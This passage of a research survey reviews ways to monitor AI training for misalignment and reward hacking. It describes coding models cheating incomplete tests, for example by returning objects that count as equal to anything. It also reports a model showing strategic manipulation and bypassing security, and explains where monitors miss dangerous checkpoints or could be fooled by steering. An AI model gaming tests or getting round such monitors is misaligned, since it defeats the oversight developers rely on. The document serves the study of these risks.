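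The monitor gave little advance notice. In four of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misalignment crossed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were in effect early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests.

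One experiment tested whether the monitor responds only to the amount of change, by comparing models trained on dangerous answers with models trained on safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high, so the monitor also responds to the kind of change.

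The monitor transfers poorly to some new settings. When calibrated on the smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, although recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, which makes sense because it measures movement from the starting point.

### Forecasts of reward hacking

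Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to forecast it in models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Abahana compared successive checkpoints' answers to the same prompt, and counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from an outside language model judge fell.

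A logistic regression using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random case of reward hacking above a random other case 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 79% of the hacks, but only about one in six of its alarms was correct, because just 6.6% of the test cases were reward hacking.

None of its ten inputs comes from the activations of the model in training:

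- the learned reward
- two judges' scores and the disagreement between them
- the answer's length, two measures of its variety of wording and one of repetition
- the reward model's uncertainty
- the trained model's drift from its starting point

The uncertainty is closest to an internal measure because Abahana estimated it by randomly switching off parts of the reward model, but the reward model is a separate network. The drift measures differences in output probabilities, not activations.

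The most heavily weighted input was the main judge's earlier score. A falling score is one of the two conditions that define reward hacking, so the forecast may partly reflect the fact that high scores have more room to fall. Abahana also split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the training and test data. The result shows that ordinary training diagnostics can help predict reward hacking to some extent, but it is not evidence for monitoring internal representations.

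In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests that it could pass by cheating, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Sustained cheating began around step 164. They derived directions for three abilities involved in cheating and recorded when each ability emerged, both in the activations and in the model's answers to direct questions about sample solutions.

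| Ability | Step, from activations | Step, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 43 | 47 |
| Working out how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

Only the third ability is specific to cheating, since honest programming also involves the first two. More importantly, Beigi and colleagues derived the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after cheating had become common, so someone watching the run at step 96 could not have used them.

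Removing all three directions cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on ordinary coding questions fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the directions also suppressed some partly correct solutions, so they contribute to more than cheating.

Beigi and colleagues based their forecasts on answers to direct questions instead of activations. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those whose answers showed all three abilities most often cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those whose answers did so least often.

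Other researchers make forecasts before training starts. *SimHack* (2026) uses reference runs with other settings to predict the first step at which at least half of a model's answers will be reward hacks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) records an expected step and a 90% window for each prediction before training models against language-model judges. Both are prospective tests, but they use the behaviour of models and judges rather than activations.

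### Internal monitoring at Anthropic

At least one developer has used internal features to monitor the training of a leading model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of the model's internals. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, an automated pipeline identified sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested, and it periodically sampled transcripts from post-training.

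*White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same summary, adds that the pipeline flagged transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile, including some that showed strategic manipulation and bypassing security. In one, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

This kind of monitoring helps people choose which transcripts to read. Tracking a trait over training requires repeating the same measurement on comparable prompts at each checkpoint. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, say these features are difficult to use in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

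### Directions as progress measures

Trait directions meet the causal link condition best of Nanda and colleagues' three conditions (smoothness, timing and causal link), because steering along them changes behaviour, and preventative steering does so during training. The evidence on timing is weaker. Beigi and colleagues found directions that moved well before cheating began, but they identified them only in hindsight. The seven-trait monitor usually flagged a problem at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test.

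How smoothly a model's internal representations change during fine-tuning depends on the training method. Nghiem and colleagues found that movement along the trait directions built up over about 60 steps with LoRA. When they trained all the weights, the movement levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

A direction also carries less information than restricted loss, which is tied to a known circuit. Movement along a direction for malice means the activations have come to resemble those produced by malicious instructions, but it doesn't show which computation caused the change. Researchers need earlier runs to learn how much movement is dangerous.

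### A loop of monitoring and intervention

Barez and colleagues propose a four-step loop for acting on such measures while training is under way:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
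4. Re-evaluate the model to confirm that the unwanted behaviour has gone and does not return with further training.

They consider persona vectors an example of every step during fine-tuning, but report that no published system runs the whole loop at scale. Other studies have demonstrated individual steps. Nghiem and colleagues chose their 6% limit from the calibration data, as the second step requires. For the third step, Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 training steps, reducing its misalignment score to 0.1%.

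An experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows why the fourth step is difficult. When they replaced the flawed tests with complete ones partway through training, cheating fell from 40% to 3%. But the model could still work out how to exploit the flawed tests, which a developer could have learned from its answers to direct questions but not from the rate of cheating alone. When the researchers brought the flawed tests back 80 steps later, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

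Checking only the internal measure could also mislead. Preventative steering acts on the same direction that the monitor tracks, so a low reading afterwards could mean either that the model lacks the trait or that the trait now depends on other directions. Telling these apart requires behavioural tests.
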